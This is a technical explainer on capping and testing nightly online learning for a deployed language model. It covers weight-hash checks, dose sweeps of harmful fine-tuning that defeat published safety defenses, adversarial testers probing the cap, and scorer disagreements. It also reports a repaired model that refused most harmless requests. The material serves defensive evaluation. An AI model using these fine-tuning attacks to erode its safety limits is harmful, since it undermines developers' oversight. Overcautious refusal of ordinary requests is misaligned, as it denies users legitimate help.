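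Controllers with stability proofs still need physical testing. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (Alan, Yildiz and Poyraz, 2017) uses projection to guard against parameter drift in a gas pressure controller. Experiments revealed a considerable delay in the actuator loop, which had to be added to the model before the controller was designed.

In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), Konatala, Müller and colleagues report the first flight tests of online reinforcement learning as an automatic flight controller on an aircraft in the Cessna Citation II's certification class. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for the national airspace. They checked 11 of their 15 requirements, including consistent behavior in similar conditions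 and stable learning over long maneuvers. They did not check the controller's behavior in turbulence, response quality, handling qualities or tolerance of an engine failure. The main reason for building such a controller is to cope with unexpected faults, but they tested this ability only indirectly, by changing the aircraft's configuration.

### What a large model lacks

Projection can keep a language model's weights in any chosen range, just as it kept the gain below 0.8. But the argument also requires that weights in that range produce safe behavior, and nobody has the facts needed to show this for a language model.

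In the worked plant, the cubic gives the exact limits on the safe gains, 1 and 36. The equivalent for the nightly assistant would be a formula for the harmful-output rate as a function of the weights, but no short equation connects a language model's weights to its replies. Researchers have certified a region of weights for some small networks and classifiers, but developers have no such limits for other models.

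The ideal parameters are also unknown. An engineer can bound the ideal gain from the physics of the aircraft, but for an assistant, it isn't clear that any weights satisfy every user and every safety specification, so the matching condition may have no solution. If the allowed set excludes every good setting, the model will stay faulty, like the plant with its gain capped at 0.8, but its failure would be less obvious.

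An adaptive controller measures its error many times a second, and its designer knows which way its command pushes the plant. The assistant receives ratings a day late, from some of its users, and those ratings rarely concern the harm in question. One weight change can also push the answers to two requests in opposite directions.

Developers can bound disturbances more easily, because clipping limits the size of each user's gradient even when the ratings are hostile. But in the proofs, disturbances also include everything the equations leave out, and without equations nobody can say how large that part is.

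A small component on top of a frozen model can meet these conditions. For example, the certificate for a linear reward model under attack uses a function of the weights in the same way as a Lyapunov function. It works because the learner's update has a known form and the attacker's data comes from a bounded set. For a large learned policy, the F-15's limiter is easier to copy than its proof, because the limiter checks only the size and persistence of each command. A robot's motor commands have both properties, but sentences don't, so an assistant would need a measurable output to limit, such as the money it pays out in refunds.

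## Testing whether a limit holds

Nobody has equations that connect a language model's weights to the safety of its replies, so a developer who limits online learning has to test whether the limit keeps the replies safe. The first tests check only the mechanism of the limit, which doesn't require reading replies, so they take little work and give exact results.

### Checking the mechanism

1. Compare the frozen weights. Before learning starts, compute a cryptographic hash of each frozen matrix, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. Compute it again on every version that is about to go live. The two must match.
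2. Measure the update. Calculate its distance from the reference model using the saved weights, in the number format that the service uses, because rounding can push a weight over the edge. For a LoRA adapter, measure $BA$.
3. Look for other routes. Put every part that may change back to its reference value, leave the rest of the system as deployed, and run a fixed set of texts through it. The token probabilities should match the reference model's, apart from tiny differences that parallel hardware can cause.

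The third check detects changes that nobody listed. For example, batch normalization keeps running averages that can change while every gradient is zero. The check would also detect a different sampling temperature, which sets how random the replies are, and an edited system prompt or a new retrieval index if the test texts pass through them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that temperature alone substantially changes safety measurements.

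Tools need a separate check because a model can do more harm once someone widens its permissions, even if its weights haven't changed. Qi and colleagues recommend versioned, tamper-evident logs. If these logs cover prompts, permissions and memory, the developer can compare the entries from any two nights line by line.

### Three kinds of data and four models

A system can pass all of these checks and still have stopped refusing, as in the freezing experiments. The developer therefore has to run the update procedure offline, with the limit switched on, using three kinds of data. Benign data shows the side effects of ordinary learning. Slightly contaminated data simulates logging errors and users who innocently reward a dangerous answer. Adversarial data comes from a tester who knows the limit and tries to get around it.

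Each run needs four models for comparison:

- the reference model, which gives the starting rate of harm;
- a model trained on the same data without the limit, which shows whether the data does any harm;
- the model trained with the limit;
- a matched control, which restricts learning by the same amount in a way that should have no special effect on safety.

Without an unrestricted model for comparison, a weak attack can be mistaken for a strong defense. In their patching experiments, Lee and colleagues excluded 18 of 90 runs because the model still refused more than a fifth of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. They also excluded Mistral-7B, which refused only 16% to 18% of those requests before fine-tuning. On OLMo-2-13B, neither five nor ten harmful examples broke the unrestricted model's refusals, so those doses could not test the freeze.

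The right control depends on the type of limit. If the limit freezes certain layers, the control freezes the same number of other layers. If it restricts the direction of an update, the control shrinks the whole update to the size of the restricted one. If it is a penalty, a reasonable control is to train without the penalty at a lower learning rate, chosen so that the model learns the task equally well.

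A dose sweep repeats the comparison with increasing numbers of harmful examples until the limit fails. Lee and colleagues used 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. The nightly assistant learns from thousands of ratings, so its developer would have to test larger numbers. The developer should also vary the number and the share of harmful ratings separately.

An attacker who knows the limit can first try fine-tuning for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied each of six published defenses to four open models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates. They measured harm at 21 points during training, using a judge that scores from 0 to 1 how useful a reply is to someone making a harmful request. The harm score was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average.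 On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

Those defenses harden a model before release, and nothing enforces them afterwards. A provider that runs its own updates can enforce a cap every night, so the result doesn't show that such a cap would fail, but it does show that one night of hostile ratings is too short a test. The tester should keep training on harmful data until the update reaches the edge of the allowed set, then search along that edge for the worst behavior the cap permits.

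### Seeds and scorers

A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In most of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a new seed changed the training examples, the test requests, the adapter's starting values and the order of the batches. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run and list this as a limitation. They also describe an earlier re-test of two defenses, in which a new seed, different training code or a different prompt template overturned the original conclusions.

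Three seeds, a common choice, can easily miss a failure. If a limit fails in 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance that none of the three runs will show it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 14 seeds.

Someone outside the original team should also repeat the test. *TamperBench* (2026) re-tested RSN-Tune, a defense that trains selected safety neurons on refusals, and found no evidence that it protected against benign fine-tuning, even when using the original code.

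The result can also depend on the scorer. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests with both a list of refusal phrases and Llama-Guard, and the two disagreed on 9,653. Of these, 8,917 contained no listed refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama-Guard, and the other 736 contained one but were rated unsafe. Lee and colleagues also used perplexity to test whether refusals were coherent. That test accepts replies that repeat a refusal phrase in a loop, because such text is very predictable, so they added a check for repetition.

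### Five checks

Lee and colleagues end their study with five checks for any defense that protects a particular place in the network. They apply to other limits as well:

1. Tell the attacker how the defense works. This catches limits that hold only because nobody has tried to avoid them, like the repair that failed once training had spread the harm over many directions.
2. Report a range of doses. This catches a defense tested only where it works.
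3. Score harmless requests. This catches a model that seems safe because it refuses almost everything. One of their repairs brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.
4. Beat a matched control. This catches a benefit that comes only from learning less.
5. Give the defender something to observe. This catches defenses that fail silently, like the repair whose failures their detector mostly missed.

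The last check matters most for online learning because a developer can't repeat a full attack study every night and needs a signal that is easy enough to monitor.

### Reading safety scores beside capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model's safety scores mean little unless its competence is measured too. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and gave each version 1,840 unsafe requests. Before fine-tuning, 27.0% of Qwen-3-4B's replies were classified as harmful. This share rose to 48.7% when the model was trained on multiple-choice science questions and fell to 5.2% when it was trained on true-or-false questions. Accuracy on the new task rose in both cases.

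Neither figure measures safety well, because both tasks teach the model to reply with a letter or a single word, and Llama-Guard can't judge such short replies reliably. Llama-Guard generally classified more replies as harmful for versions whose replies had higher perplexity.

Lost competence can also make a model look safe. Zloczower and colleagues attacked a Qwen3-8B model they had protected with a defense called VAA, and its harm score rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. The score fell because the model had lost the competence to give useful harmful advice, not because its safety had recovered. Over the same run, its average accuracy on four general tests dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to chance on four-option questions. On Zephyr-7B, VAA kept the harm score below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model started at 42.5% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected one.

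The remedy is to choose the training settings by accuracy on a task with checkable answers, as someone who wanted to use the model would, and then measure safety on the resulting model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the replies to the safety questions. They also suggest rewriting those questions in the format of the new task, so that a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions has to choose between harmful and harmless options.

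The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than before on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another.

### How many replies a test needs

If a model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent replies is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$N \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

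If $N$ replies contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the harmful-output rate is below $3/N$. The table applies this bound to the nightly assistant, which sends a million replies a day. The last column is the chance that a version exactly as safe as the reference model, which produces one harmful reply per million, passes the test with no failures.

| Rate to rule out | Replies needed, none harmful | Equivalent traffic | Chance that a version like the reference passes |
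|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43 minutes | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 days | 5% |

The last row doesn't fit a nightly schedule. The developer would have to generate three days' worth of replies before each update, and 95% of versions as good as the reference would still fail. A judge model that wrongly flags one reply in a thousand would also send 3,000 replies to human readers every night.

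Testing every night requires even more replies, because each test has a 5% chance of passing a version whose rate is exactly at the limit. Keeping the chance of any such mistake over a year below 5% raises the number of replies needed each night from $3/p$ to about $8.9/p$, which is 890,000 for a limit of one in 100,000.

Small tests are still worth running. If the reference model's harmful-output rate is one in a million, a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows that rate to rise to at most 0.16%. About 1,900 replies without a harmful output are enough to rule out a rate that high.

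As with certificates, the easiest way to run fewer tests is to test only requests that try to elicit the harmful reply. Suppose 100 of the day's million requests do. A failure rate of one in 100,000 over all traffic would then mean failing on 10% of those 100, and 30 such test requests without a failure would rule that out. This assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that ordinary requests never produce the harmful reply.

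One reply per request isn't enough, though, because it can miss rare harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% produced at least one harmful reply. A harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

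To avoid so much sampling, they use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's hidden states that makes it more willing to do harm, sample $k$ replies $y_i$ from this altered model $q$, and estimate the original model's rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives one particular harmful reply 20% of the time and the real model gives it once in 10,000. Among 500 samples, about 100 are harmful and each counts as 0.0005, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It will usually underestimate any harm that the altered model rarely produces, so the developer has to choose the altered model again when an update may have taught a new kind of harm.

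In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test request produces the bad behavior, and fit a line to the ten highest values of $-\ln(-\ln p)$ against the logarithm of the number of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has $p = 0.0001$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $p = 0.001$. Then a tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9 for the riskiest request in 100,000, so $p \approx 2\%$.

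One study used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, which is false if attackers search for better wordings after release.

### Testing sequences of updates

A limit that holds for each update may not hold over many updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their rule accepted a new version if it was better on one of two measures (the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy ones it clears) and at most five points worse on the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update.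 Every version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower each by 12.5 points.

Comparing proposals only with the first version had a different weakness. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. By then the first version was such an easy standard that this rule performed about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues got better results by requiring each version to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions and by limiting the expected number of wrong approvals. Their error limits are designed for a constant patient population, and they warn that controlling errors becomes extremely difficult when trends over time keep changing which updates are acceptable.

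The test should compare the nightly assistant's harmful-output rate with that of the fixed reference model. It should compare the assistant's usefulness with both the reference model and the versions approved since then, because otherwise the assistant could lose a year's gains and still pass.

Before launch, the developer can rehearse the process by replaying several months of logged ratings through the real update code, with a simulated attacker taking part every night. Testing after nights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 takes only nine evaluations, but a sudden loss could go unnoticed between tests, like the one between rounds 50 and 60 in the simulated refund agent. A measure that takes little compute should therefore run every night. The rehearsal should end with a rollback and then the hash comparison, to confirm that the rollback worked.

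### Symptoms and responses

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of a frozen matrix has changed | A bug in the update code, or a merged adapter | Stop learning and restore the reference files |
| With every writable part reset, the system still differs from the reference | A change in normalization averages, prompts, settings or indexes | Stop learning, find the route and add it to the list |
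| The update sits at the edge of its limit night after night | A lasting preference among users, or a persistent attacker | Stop learning and read the ratings before considering a wider limit |
| Harm stays low at small doses and jumps at larger ones | The limit stops accidents but not attacks | Tighten the limit, the filters and the cap on each user |
| The harm score and perplexity both jump | The model has lost competence, and the judge can't read its replies | Roll back and have people read a sample |
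| Harm falls, but refusals of harmless requests rise | The model has become too cautious | Roll back and add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones |
| Every nightly comparison passes, but the gap to the reference grows | Small losses that add up | Roll back to the last version within the limit and anchor to the reference |
| Users report a harm that the tests missed | The test requests don't cover it | Roll back, add the case to the tests and stop learning until a new version passes |
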